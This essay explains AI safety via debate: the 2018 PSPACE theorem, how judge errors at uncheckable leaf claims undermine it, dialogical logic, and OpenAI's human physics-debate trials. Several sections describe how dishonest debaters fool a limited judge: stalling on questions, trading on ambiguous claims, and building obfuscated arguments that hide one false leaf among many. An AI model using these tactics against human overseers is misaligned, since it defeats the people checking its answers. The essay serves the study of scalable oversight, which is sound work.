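# AI debate's complexity-theoretic guarantee when the last claim cannot be checked

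## What debate promises, and the claim on which it rests

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for people to answer, or even to grade, unaided. Two AI systems argue over an answer in short statements, and a human, or a weaker AI model standing in for one, decides who won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method at OpenAI, in *AI safety via debate*, to fill a gap in training by human feedback. A system can learn a task by imitating people who can do it. If people can only recognise a good result, such as a robot's backflip, they can still score the system's attempts. Neither approach works when an answer's flaws are too subtle for a person to notice. A second system could point out such a flaw, but its criticism may also be flawed, and so may the reply to that criticism. Debate makes this series of criticisms and replies into a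 game between the two systems.

Developers would train the debaters by self-play, in which a system improves by competing against copies of itself. The program AlphaZero became better than every human at the board game Go this way. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras note in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) that this was possible because a computer can easily work out who has won a finished game. Philosophy has no such win condition, so debate uses a judge's verdict on one small disputed claim instead.

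### How a debate runs

Two debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "choose the debater who said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, so neither debater benefits from letting the other's error pass. After training, the system can give its answer without running the debate.

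The 2018 paper illustrates this with a person asking where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has nothing left that would change the judge's mind, she resigns and Bali wins. The debate stops when a debater gives up, which may be long after the judge first feels sure. A judge who decided after hearing only the two answers would not have heard about the passport. Alice also may not switch to Hawaii halfway through, because Bali would still have beaten Alaska, her original answer.

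The debate could have gone differently. Alice might have said that Bali is too hot, Bob that the judge prefers heat to cold, Alice that Alaska is pleasant in summer, and Bob that it is January. The debate tree contains all the ways a debate could go, with each claim broken down into the subclaims that support it. A leaf claim is a claim at the end of a branch, which the judge must decide directly. The whole tree is far too large to show anyone, and a single debate follows one branch to its end. The judge can infer something about the other branches from that one because Alice wanted to win and chose the objection she thought strongest. If it failed, her weaker objections would presumably have failed too. This inference depends on the debaters' skill, and *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an article on the human side of the proposal, warns that answers get worse when debaters are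 bad at predicting which arguments will win.

The theory simplifies the roles so that Alice defends an answer and Bob tries to refute it. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting primes. Suppose Alice says that there are 78,499 primes below one million, one more than the true figure. The judge cannot count them all, but Alice must also say how many lie below 500,000 and how many above, and these two figures must add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two figures is wrong, and Bob picks out a wrong one. Alice then has to split that part in the same way. After twenty halvings, a single number remains, which Alice counts as prime and Bob does not. The judge tests that number, having otherwise only checked Alice's addition.

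### Easy to check, and harder than that

Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. For example, if the steps grow with the square of the length, an input twice as long takes four times as many steps. An algorithm whose steps double with every added symbol does not run in polynomial time, and going from ten symbols to twenty raises its steps from about a thousand to about a million. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time. In the theory of debate, polynomial time represents the amount of computation a limited judge can do.

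NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that can be checked in polynomial time. For example, a driver with a list of addresses may want to know whether a round trip of under 100 kilometres exists. Finding one may be hard, but anyone given a route can check it by adding up the distances. That sum doesn't show whether the route is the *shortest*, which depends on the lengths of the other routes. In March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden, but researchers needed until May 2004, and the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one computer, to prove that no shorter one existed, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* No one has proved whether every problem in NP also lies in P, which is known as the P versus NP question. Most researchers suspect that the answer is no, according to Quanta Magazine's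 *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023).

An opponent changes the position of the person checking the route. Alice says that her route is the shortest. If Bob knows a shorter one he shows it, and the judge adds up two columns of distances. If Bob is good enough to have found any shorter route, his silence settles the question. Each further exchange extends the judge's reach in a similar way:

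| Statements before the verdict | When the answer is "yes" | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | The judge's own calculation gives "yes" | P |
| One, by Alice | Some statement of Alice's satisfies the judge | NP |
| Two | Some statement of Alice's holds up against every reply by Bob | The second level of the "polynomial hierarchy", a ladder of classes above NP |
| A number that grows polynomially with the question's length | Alice can answer whatever Bob says, to the end | PSPACE |

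PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and any amount of time. Such a computer can go through a huge number of cases if it erases its work after each one and keeps only a running result. Problems in PSPACE include counting primes and playing Go perfectly with a limit on the number of turns. PSPACE contains all of NP, and complexity theorists believe it is far larger, though they have not proved it.

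### The 2018 theorem and its assumptions

The theorem of Irving and colleagues concerns optimal play, meaning that each debater always makes the best available move. For every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play gives the right answer in a debate of polynomially many statements. Direct judging, where a single system presents an answer and the same kind of judge checks it, handles only problems in NP. The proof uses the standard fact that any PSPACE problem can be rewritten as a game of alternating moves whose final position is easy to score.

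Under the theorem, a suitable judge exists for a given problem, but a particular person may not be suitable. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results "analogies only" and base the practical case for debate on the separate claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. They write that whether this claim holds in a given setting is an empirical matter.

Later theory divides the guarantee into completeness, which means that a debater can always successfully defend a true answer, and soundness, which means that a debater can always refute a false one. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a version in which an honest Alice with a correct claim wins whatever Bob does, and an honest Bob facing an incorrect claim wins with overwhelming probability whatever Alice does.

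The 2018 result depends on three assumptions. First, the debaters play optimally, and the theorem gives them unlimited computing power to do so. Debaters with limited power may run into obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw neither debater can find. Second, the question breaks down into steps, so that the judge can apply a rule to decide each claim from its subclaims, and each branch ends within the number of statements allowed. Third, the judge is right about the last claim in the branch. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats judges as limited but free of error.

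Current work still relies on a weaker form of that last assumption, one that allows some human error. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines the argument a developer would have to make to show that a system trained by debate is safe. One of its premises, "good human input", is that human answers reward correct claims reliably enough on the questions judges actually receive.

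*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) asks how little of a debate the judge needs to read. For a yes-or-no question that a circuit of a million logic gates can compute, about 23 bits are enough, because Alice writes out the entire computation, Bob points to one gate, and the judge looks only at that gate. This saves human time, but it also means that nothing else in the procedure will catch a mistake the judge makes at that gate, which is the leaf of the debate.

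### Four ways a leaf claim can resist checking

A leaf claim is uncheckable when the judge has no procedure that reliably gives the right answer. This can happen for quite different reasons, which call for different remedies.

Sometimes a question has a true answer that would take too much computation to find. Suppose two debaters settle who wins a board game by playing it out, with a limit of 100 moves, and the game is still undecided at move 100. The rules alone determine whether the claim "White wins from here" is true, but the judge cannot work it out. A longer debate would help. If that is not possible, Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater who admits that the question would take too long to resolve and can defend that admission against the opponent.

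In other cases the judge lacks the evidence. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin flip the judge has not seen. Even if both debaters know that it came up heads, their arguments cannot settle the question for the judge, though showing the coin would.

A more difficult case is a judge who feels no need for help but whose verdict may be systematically wrong. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* cites an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés, giving otherwise identical applications names that sounded either White or African American. The names significantly changed the chance of a response. If a debate about hiring ended on the claim "this applicant deserves an interview", a judge with the same bias would decide it partly by the applicant's name.

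Adding more judges does not correct an error that the judges share. If judges err independently, a majority of 101 is right about 98 percent of the time when each judge is right 60 percent of the time, but wrong about 98 percent of the time when each is right only 40 percent of the time. Repeated sampling deals with random mistakes, but Irving (2025) argues in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* that a protocol has to find different questions to ask if it is to withstand systematic ones.

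Finally, there may be no truth independent of what people would accept on reflection. Take the claim that it is worse for one person to be tortured than for an enormous number of people each to get a speck of dust in the eye. On one view of ethics, the claim is true or false whatever anyone thinks of it, while on another, the right answer is the one people would settle on after thinking it through. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes an idealised version of that process, in which someone helps us see and avoid our biases, and we have all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. Philosophers call the end point "reflective equilibrium". The article says it is doubtful that this notion is well defined for actual humans. In any case, a judge at the end of a debate can only report a current opinion, which may differ from the one that reflection would produce.

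Some steps in philosophical arguments are easier to settle. Whether a conclusion follows from its premises is a matter of logic, and some premises are plain matters of fact. But most of the premises that philosophers keep disputing are not factual in this way. In a thought experiment the author stipulates the facts, so the judge is not missing any evidence, and nobody knows of a calculation that would eventually give the answer. Carlsmith writes in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that philosophers instead move back and forth between intuitions about particular cases and more systematic principles. They give the intuitions real but limited weight, and they can still disagree about which way of harmonising the two to endorse.

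So the judge at the end of a philosophical debate will usually consult an intuition. Philosophers disagree about whether that intuition is a possibly biased guide to an independent truth or part of what makes an answer correct, so the judge cannot even assume which type of leaf it has. The essay *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* suggests that philosophy may have no fixed number of rounds after which every problem is settled, unlike mathematics, where a proof settles a dispute much as a short certificate does in NP. If that is right, the assumption that a branch reaches its end within the allowed statements is also in doubt.

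## A debate over a logical formula, with and without truth values at the end

A single short formula is enough to show why the 2018 theorem holds. In a quantified Boolean formula, every variable is either true (1) or false (0), and the phrase "there is" or "for every" introduces each one. This formula has three variables:

*There is an x such that for every y there is a z with (x or y) and (not-x or z) and (not-y or z).*

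An "or" holds when at least one of its two parts is true, and the formula requires all three brackets to hold. Alice says that the formula is true and Bob says that it is false. They settle the matter by choosing values in the order in which the variables appear. Alice chooses for "there is" and Bob for "for every", so Alice sets x, Bob sets y once he has seen x, and Alice sets z once she has seen both. The judge then puts the three values into the brackets. Alice wins if all three hold, and otherwise Bob wins. The debate tree has eight leaves:

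| x (Alice) | y (Bob) | z (Alice) | Brackets that fail | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | (x or y) | Bob |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | (x or y) | Bob |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | (not-y or z) | Bob |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | none | Alice |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | (not-x or z) | Bob |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | none | Alice |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | (not-x or z), (not-y or z) | Bob |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | none | Alice |

Working backwards from the leaves shows how perfect players would play. If Alice opens with x = 1, she can answer either choice of y with z = 1 and win. If she opens with x = 0, Bob replies y = 0 and she loses whatever she picks for z. So she opens with x = 1. The formula is therefore true, because when x = 1, every y has a z that satisfies it. An actual debate would show the judge only one row of the table, perhaps the sixth, which does not prove the formula because it leaves the case y = 1 open. The judge has to rely on Bob, who would have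 chosen y = 1 if that had given him a win.

The argument extends to any number of variables by induction. With no variables left to choose, the judge evaluates the formula, so Alice wins exactly when it is true. Suppose the result holds for all formulas with n variables, and take one with n + 1. If it begins with "there is an x", it is true exactly when at least one of two shorter formulas is true, the one with x = 0 or the one with x = 1. Alice chooses between them. If either is true, she picks it and can win from there, and if both are false, Bob can win whichever she picks. If the formula begins with "for every x", both shorter formulas have to be true, and Bob chooses between them, so he picks a false one if he can.

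Alice therefore has a winning strategy, a plan that wins whatever Bob does, exactly when the formula is true. When it is false, Bob has one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games*, Ernst Zermelo already knew in 1913 that one of the two players must have a winning strategy in any game of limited length that has no hidden moves and cannot end in a draw.

### Why such games capture PSPACE

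The theorem needs two further steps. One is to show that these games can be solved in PSPACE. The game tree for a formula with 100 variables has more than 10^30 leaves, but a computer can visit them one at a time, storing only the path to the current leaf and an interim result for each level above it. This takes a few hundred bits.

The other is that anyone can turn a PSPACE problem into a game of this kind. Suppose a program's memory, including its place in its instructions, fits into 100 bits. The memory can then be in at most 2^100 different states. A program that returned to an earlier state would repeat itself forever, so if it finishes, it finishes within 2^100 steps. Alice claims that it finishes with "yes". She writes down the state halfway through, and Bob picks the half he disputes. They repeat this on that half, and after 100 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the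 judge checks by comparing the states before and after it.

If Alice's claim is false, at least one half is false whatever midpoint she names, and Bob can stay on a false half until the end. If her claim is true, she names the real midpoints, and every half Bob can pick is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues sketch the proof this way, and the 2018 method for counting primes uses the same halving. Each midpoint corresponds to 100 variables introduced by "there is", and each of Bob's choices corresponds to one variable introduced by "for every", so the exchange is a quantified formula with about 10,000 variables. The halving requires each state to determine the next. Irving and colleagues point out that it would not work for simulating a process that involves chance.

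This part of the theory is much older than AI safety. In *Alternation*, Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer (1981) studied an imaginary computer called an alternating Turing machine. When its computation branches, some steps require at least one branch to succeed and others require every branch to succeed. These two kinds of step correspond to the moves of two opposing players. They showed that such a machine can solve in polynomial time exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve with polynomial memory. The 2018 theorem is this result with Alice and Bob as the players and a judge at the end.

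In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE, which reaches the same class with one prover and no opponent. IP contains the problems on which a single untrusted prover can convince a judge who tosses coins and asks random questions, and a false claim fails with high probability. In Shamir's proof, the formula is rewritten as a polynomial and the judge tests it at random points, so someone must write the formula out in full. A debate judge only has to answer at one leaf, and can therefore be a person whose way of judging nobody knows how to write down. This is a reason to prefer two debaters to one prover when people do the judging.

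### How little the judge has to read

In the formula game, the judge reads every move. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Probabilistic Debate Systems*, imagined a voter who is too busy to catch more than a few bits of a debate between two candidates. They found that the right debate format lets this voter judge the debate anyway. *Random Debators and the Hardness of Approximating Stochastic Functions* (1993) states the result precisely. A problem is in PSPACE if and only if it has a debate in which the judge tosses a number of coins logarithmic in the question's length and then reads a constant number of bits. Drucker, in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, later made such debates much shorter, with a length close to the size of the circuit that defines the ordinary debate.

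Brown-Cohen and colleagues remove the coin tosses and also count the bits of the question that the judge reads. Their measure, Debate Query Complexity, is the smallest number of bits that always lets the judge reach the right answer. They prove that debate can decide a problem exactly when this number grows no faster than the logarithm of the question's length. (Strictly, the class is PSPACE/poly, in which the judge may also have a hint of polynomial length that depends only on how long the question is.)

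There is a matching lower limit on how many bits the judge must read. If a judge reads q bits, choosing each based on the bits already read, there are fewer than 2^q different positions the judge could ever read, across all possible sequences of bit values. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge therefore has to read about 20 bits. The 23 bits that suffice for a circuit with a million gates are close to that minimum. Letting the judge use randomness and be wrong up to a third of the time lowers the limit by only three bits.

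The proof uses cross-examination, as in the million-gate example. Alice writes down a computation, and Bob picks out one step of it. The judge is unlikely to make a mistake at such a leaf, because there is only a single "not", "or" or "and" to check. The method works only because a computation produces the leaf's truth value. Alice has no comparable list of steps leading to the verdict that one outcome is morally worse than another. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how questions about human values would change the number of bits.

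### One wrong verdict

Suppose now that the judge evaluates seven of the eight leaves correctly but wrongly awards x = y = z = 1 to Bob. If Alice opens with x = 1, Bob replies y = 1. Alice then loses whichever z she picks, because the judge correctly rejects z = 0 and wrongly rejects z = 1. If she opens with x = 0, Bob still wins by replying y = 0. Alice therefore loses even though her claim is true and she plays perfectly.

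A mistake against her at x = 1, y = 0, z = 1 would have the same effect. None of the other six possible mistakes would do harm on its own, because Alice never needs the leaf at x = 0, y = 1, z = 1, and the other five mistakes would favour her when she is already winning. If the judge wrongly rejects 1, 1, 1 but also wrongly accepts 1, 1, 0, the two mistakes cancel out and Alice wins again, by defending a false leaf.

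The share of leaves that a judge gets right is therefore a poor guide to the outcome. Irving and colleagues infer from the theorem that, above some threshold of judge performance, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can do. In the example, a judge who evaluates 87.5 percent of the leaves correctly still gets the whole question wrong. The location of the mistakes matters as much as their number, and both debaters have an incentive to look for them.

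Suppose Alice is defending a false claim and has 20 different arguments for it. Bob can refute each argument, but only at one leaf. At each of these 20 leaves there is a 5 percent chance, independent of the others, that the judge errs in Alice's favour. If she picked an argument at random, she would win 5 percent of the time. But the probability that the judge gets all 20 leaves right is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. In the remaining 64 percent of cases at least one argument wins, and Alice, playing optimally, picks one that does. With 100 arguments her chance of winning is over 99 percent. To keep her chance to 5 percent with 20 arguments, the judge could err at only about one leaf in 400.

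These figures apply only to systematic errors, since Alice cannot predict where a judge will make a random slip. They also assume that the errors are spread across the leaves. If all 20 leaves were versions of one question, the judge might get them all right or all wrong, and Alice's chance would stay at 5 percent.

Bob can exploit systematic errors too. If a true claim rests on 20 premises that must all hold, and the judge has a 5 percent chance of wrongly rejecting each, Bob has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one that the judge would wrongly reject. Exploiting these errors would be harder if the argument still held with a few premises rejected.

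A small experiment by Irving and colleagues shows something similar. Two programs, one honest and one lying, debated which digit a handwritten image showed by taking turns revealing single pixels to a judge program that could not see the rest. From six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels and the liar had to commit to one false digit at the start, the honest debater won 88.9 percent of the time. It won 74.4 percent of the time when the liar did not have to commit and any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar. With four pixels, the honest debater won 85.2 percent of the time with commitment and 59.7 percent without.

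The honest debater benefited from choosing the evidence, but the liar had more ways to win. The judge's errors on random pixels were fairly scattered, whereas successful lies were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9. For instance, a 5 was easy to pass off as an 8. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because the rules let debaters reveal only bright pixels, so an honest debater could not show a dark spot where an 8 would have been bright.

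Optimal play does not correct such errors because the induction starts from the judge's verdicts at the leaves and works up the tree one choice at a time. Every later step remains valid if a fallible judge's verdicts replace the correct ones. Optimal play therefore yields the value of the tree under the judge's verdicts, which is guaranteed to be the truth only if those verdicts are true.

### Learning how the judge will rule

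Optimal play also requires the debaters to know how the judge would rule at every leaf. They do not know this at the start of training, and Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) ask whether they can learn it in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. In their model, a new question arrives in each round. Alice proposes an answer, the two debaters exchange arguments, and they hear the judge's verdict but never the true answer. The debaters know a set of possible judges that includes the real one. Optimal play would give the right answer with any judge in the set, so the debaters only need to find out which judge they have.

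Trying to win is not always enough to solve that problem. In one example, Alice answers a single yes-or-no question and can use either of two arguments. The judge gives the correct answer whatever Bob replies if she uses the good argument, but follows Bob's reply if she uses the bad one. Alice does not know which argument is good, so she tries a random combination of answer and argument and keeps it as long as it wins.

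Suppose Bob wants to minimise the number of debates he loses in the worst case. In the worst case he loses all of them whatever he does, so every strategy is equally good by this standard, including always backing Alice's answer. If he does that, then with a probability of one in four Alice starts with the wrong answer and the bad argument, the judge agrees with her, and she makes the same mistake in every later round. Counting only the losses Bob could have avoided fixes this. His best strategy is then to contradict Alice every time, and she makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

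Opposition can fail even with this better objective. In another example, the debaters know the right answer to every question but one, and for that question they do not know which of two arguments the judge will accept. Opposed debaters can be wrong in half of all rounds, while a cooperating pair makes at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues conclude that developers should explore training with cooperating debaters. But the pair in their model shares the goal of giving correct answers, and developers would turn to debate because they cannot assume that an AI system has this goal.

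Lechner and colleagues also let the judge make mistakes. Let d be the number of wrong answers that the best cooperating pair gives with a flawless judge. They construct cases in which k wrong verdicts force any pair to give wrong answers in proportion to kd, and they describe a randomised strategy that keeps the expected number to at most 16kd. The rate of wrong answers in debate may therefore stay well above the rate of wrong verdicts, whereas in standard online learning, where the learner sees a label after every guess, it can approach the rate of wrong labels.

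These are worst-case results about sets of judges devised for the proofs, and they do not estimate how often a trained language model would go wrong. They suggest, however, that a judge's mistakes can do more harm in training than in a single game between players who already know how the judge will rule.

### Debates without truth values

Logicians have studied a kind of debate in which nobody ever rules on a leaf. The philosopher Paul Lorenzen proposed it in 1958 and developed it with Kuno Lorenz. A proponent, here Alice, states a formula and an opponent, here Bob, challenges it. Each logical word has its own rule:

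- When a player asserts "A and B", the other player picks one of the two, and the first must assert it.
- When a player asserts "A or B", the other player can ask which, and the first picks one and asserts it.
- To challenge "if A then B", a player asserts A, and the other has to answer with B.
- To challenge "not A", a player asserts A. The other has no defence and can only counterattack.

Further rules limit how often the players may repeat themselves, and a player with no permitted move left loses.

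Elementary claims, which contain no logical words, take the place of leaf claims. Alice may assert one only if Bob has already asserted it, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* explains. Bob may assert one whenever the other rules allow it, even if Alice has not.

Suppose Alice defends the inference that a particular act is wrong from two premises: if the act deceives someone, it is wrong, and it does deceive someone. Bob challenges her by asserting the two premises together. Alice asks him for the second, and he asserts that the act deceives someone. She asks for the first, and he asserts that if the act deceives someone, it is wrong. She challenges this conditional by asserting that the act deceives someone, which she may do because Bob has said so. Bob must answer that the act is wrong. Alice repeats his claim as her reply to his original challenge, and Bob has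 no move left. He had only one permitted move at every turn, so Alice would have won against any opponent.

A judge of this dialogue only needs to check that each move follows the rules and that Bob had already made any elementary claim Alice asserts. Neither check requires an opinion about the act.

The central theorem about these games is that Alice has a winning strategy exactly when her formula is provable in intuitionistic logic. This logic is stricter than classical logic, and a proof of "A or B" must contain a proof of A or a proof of B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* (2022) credits Walter Felscher with the first correct and complete proof of the theorem, in 1985. Felscher's proof includes procedures for converting any winning strategy into a formal proof and any formal proof into a winning strategy.

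The claim "the act is wrong or it is not wrong" shows how the two logics differ. Bob asks which of the two Alice means. She cannot say that the act is wrong, because Bob has not said so, so she says that it is not wrong. Bob challenges this by asserting that it is wrong, and she loses. If the rules let her answer Bob's first question a second time, however, she can repeat his assertion and win, although neither version of the debate establishes whether the act is wrong. When the rules allow this second answer, Alice has a winning strategy for exactly the formulas that classical logic can prove.

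In the games of the Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka, the players again choose parts of a sentence, or objects it refers to, until they reach an elementary claim. Whether that claim is true in a given situation decides who wins. Alice has a winning strategy exactly when the whole sentence is true in that situation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on logic and games. The debate over the formula with eight leaves is a game of this type. In Hintikka's version of "the act is wrong or it is not wrong", Alice wins in one move by picking the true half, but someone has to know which half is true.

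Saarinen (1981), in *Dialogue Semantics Versus Game-Theoretical Semantics*, uses the same formula to compare the two approaches. Lorenzen's games define validity, or truth whatever the facts are, while Hintikka's define truth in a particular situation. Saarinen takes the sentence "there is a UCLA linebacker who weighs over 250 pounds". To verify it, a player has to produce such a person and show that he fits the description. Lorenzen's rules do not refer to anything outside the language, so players following them would never have to weigh anyone.

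The comparison shows that when nobody can check the leaves of an AI debate, the judge can still obtain a conditional result, namely that the conclusion follows if certain premises hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dialogical logic describes a version of the rules that fits this case closely. Bob first concedes certain premises, and Alice must then reach her conclusion using only what he has granted. The entry traces the idea to Plato's *Gorgias*, where the best support for a claim is that the opponent has already conceded it or is committed to it by earlier concessions.

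Bob's concessions are weak evidence that the premises are true. In Lorenzen's games, he grants whatever he needs for his challenge, whether or not he believes it. In an AI debate, a concession is stronger evidence if Bob could have won by exposing a false premise. When the premise is a leaf the judge cannot check, Bob may know it is false but be unable to show it. His concession then shows only that he expected to lose an argument about it.

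Critics of dialogical logic complain that players cannot ask for the reasons behind an elementary claim. In some later versions they can, and the player who made the claim must then give reasons for it. But if the claim is moral, somebody has to decide whether those reasons are good enough, so the debate still ends at an uncheckable leaf.

Philosophers also disagree about whether such games explain anything about logic. In an exchange with Krabbe, Hodges argues that they offer useful metaphors but no real analysis of logical concepts, while Krabbe tries to defend Lorenzen's approach. Winning strategies correspond to proofs whoever is right. But Hodges's doubt matters in practice to anyone who would train AI systems on such games, because they need to know what a player achieves by winning. A system rewarded for winning Lorenzen's dialogues would learn to draw valid conclusions from whatever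 premises it received, and nothing in the reward would favor true premises.

Deciding whether a conclusion follows from its premises can still be hard without help. Richard Statman proved in 1979 that deciding whether a formula is provable in intuitionistic logic is as hard as any problem in PSPACE, even when the formula contains no "there is" or "for every". A limited judge could therefore learn from a debate that a conclusion follows from its premises when the judge could not have worked this out alone.

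Even then, somebody has to translate the argument into a formula, and a word such as "wrong" must mean the same thing in every premise, which people may dispute. And when arguments can use "every" and "some" without limiting the objects they cover, no algorithm can decide in all cases whether an argument is valid, so any limit on debate length that someone could calculate in advance would be too short for some valid arguments.

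## Physics debates in which nobody could find the flaw

The proofs assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power. In 2019 a team at OpenAI began to study how debate works between people, whose computing power is limited. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the first six months of this work. Two people who understood a physics question played the AI systems, and someone who did not understand it played the judge. The team reasoned that a physicist who is paid according to how good the answers look to a layperson has an incentive to give lazy and incorrect answers, and that an AI system with superhuman knowledge of physics would have the same incentive. The team wanted rules under which the layperson would reliably reward correct answers.

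Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. In one of them, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the reader must work out whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. The level stays the same because floating ice displaces its own weight in water, the meltwater weighs as much as the ice did, and the air weighs almost nothing. One debater argued honestly for the right answer and the other argued for a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

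The team looked for questions that attentive judges often got wrong and that the debaters could answer because they understood the physics. A question about slinkies caused trouble because videos showed what a slinky does, but nobody on the team could easily explain why. Several other questions looked promising until someone preparing the dishonest side found a reasonable case for a different answer.

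Finding good judges was also hard. The team first planned to have debaters take turns writing up to 350 characters, and to have many workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, judge the transcripts. The workers tended to hurry, so the team switched to better judges, who could also talk to the debaters. The debates still did not work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

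The team later went back to recruiting judges online, but screened them. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (December 2020) that they accepted people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. The physics condition was meant to ensure that the debate questions would be hard for the judges. In August 2020, Barnes had invited outsiders to play the dishonest side in *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*. They would face trained honest debaters, who were paid $30 an hour, and the judges would have five minutes for the final round.

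This work was exploratory. The team would try a set of rules, see how the dishonest side got away with a wrong answer, and change the rules. In 2021, Barnes told Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for the work. The two write-ups give neither the number of debates nor the share of correct verdicts, so they do not show how far the judges fell short of 90 percent.

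### Rules against evasion and ambiguity

Dishonest debaters often got away with not answering questions. In a debate about floating ice, one debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if some parts of the ice were denser than others. The dishonest opponent stalled by pretending not to understand and asked a new question in return. A judge who doesn't know the physics can't tell which of the two questions matters.

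The team therefore divided debates into rounds. In each round, both debaters support their position with two to four claims, using at most 250 characters, and then object to each other's claims. A debater can concede or dispute each objection. One disputed objection becomes the subject of the next round, a step the team called recursion. This narrows a dispute about physics as halving narrows the prime-counting debate. The rounds continue until no dispute remains or the debate reaches its maximum depth. The judge decides only the last round, and its winner wins the debate.

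Someone has to choose which objection to pursue, and a dishonest debater could use that choice to ask the same question again and again. Under a later rule, debaters give up a small part of their score to choose. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is regains those points on reaching it, whereas a dishonest debater attacking a correct argument keeps losing points without finding a mistake.

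Short claims were often ambiguous. One dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the total displacement may not. If it means the ice and the air inside it, an increase in its displacement would make the water spill over, but its displacement does not increase. The dishonest debater used whichever meaning suited the claim under attack, and the honest debater could not reliably explain the trick to the judge in so few characters.

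The team's remedy was cross-examination. Each time an AI debater makes a claim, the developers save a copy of the debater, and the opponent can later ask this copy what the claim meant. The copy has no record of which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it cannot choose the convenient meaning. If it answers "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it answers "ice and air", the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If repeated questions get different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. Human debaters cannot be copied, so in one version a teammate who had read the debate only up to the disputed claim answered instead.

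The scoring also had to allow for uncertainty. Suppose a claim has a 98 percent chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98 percent while the dishonest one says 99.99 percent. A judge who picks the debater with the closer prediction will choose the dishonest one whenever the claim is true, which is 98 percent of the time. The team adopted a scoring rule under which a debater earns the most on average by giving the honest figure.

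### One false claim among 1,024

Barnes thought the new rules had dealt with evasion and ambiguity, but they did not help against an argument that neither debater fully understood. The team ran into this problem when Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She believed that without friction the water had to squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But according to the Bernoulli principle, pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, which seemed to mean that one pipe had higher pressure and so squirted farther. As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure the argument from Bernoulli was wrong, but she could not find the mistake.

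The judge might have found the perpetual-motion argument more convincing. But the judge would then be comparing two whole arguments, both long, when debate is meant to let judges decide one small claim instead.

Barnes and Christiano call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. They use an example from formal logic to show how a debater can build such an argument for any false claim.

Suppose Alice is defending a false claim F. She picks a proposition A that, as far as either debater knows, is as likely to be true as false. She claims "A" and "if A, then F", which together imply F. Because F is false, exactly one of these two claims is false, and which one depends on whether A is true. Bob knows that F is false but not which of the two claims to attack.

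Whichever he attacks, Alice splits it again. To support A she picks another fifty-fifty proposition, B. She could claim "B" and "if B, then A", but if A happened to be true and B false, this would add a second false claim to her argument. So she claims "if B, then A" and "if (if B, then A), then A". These also imply A. When A is true, both are true whatever B is, and when A is false, exactly one of them is false. She splits "if A, then F" in the same way, using a third proposition C. With an arrow for "if … then", the four leaves are as follows:

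| A | B | C | The only false leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | true | either | B → A |
| false | false | either | (B → A) → A |
| true | either | true | C → (A → F) |
| true | either | false | (C → (A → F)) → (A → F) |

Each leaf has a one in four chance of being the false one. Every further round doubles the number of leaves, but still only one is false. After k rounds there are 2^k leaves, so after ten rounds a random check has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the false one. Bob does no better by steering the debate, because he has to guess correctly at ten forks in a row. Alice needs only ten propositions, one for each fork the debate reaches.

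A debater with unlimited computing power could work out which leaf is false, so the example does not contradict the 2018 theorem. The example applies to debaters who can know a conclusion is false without knowing why a particular argument for it fails.

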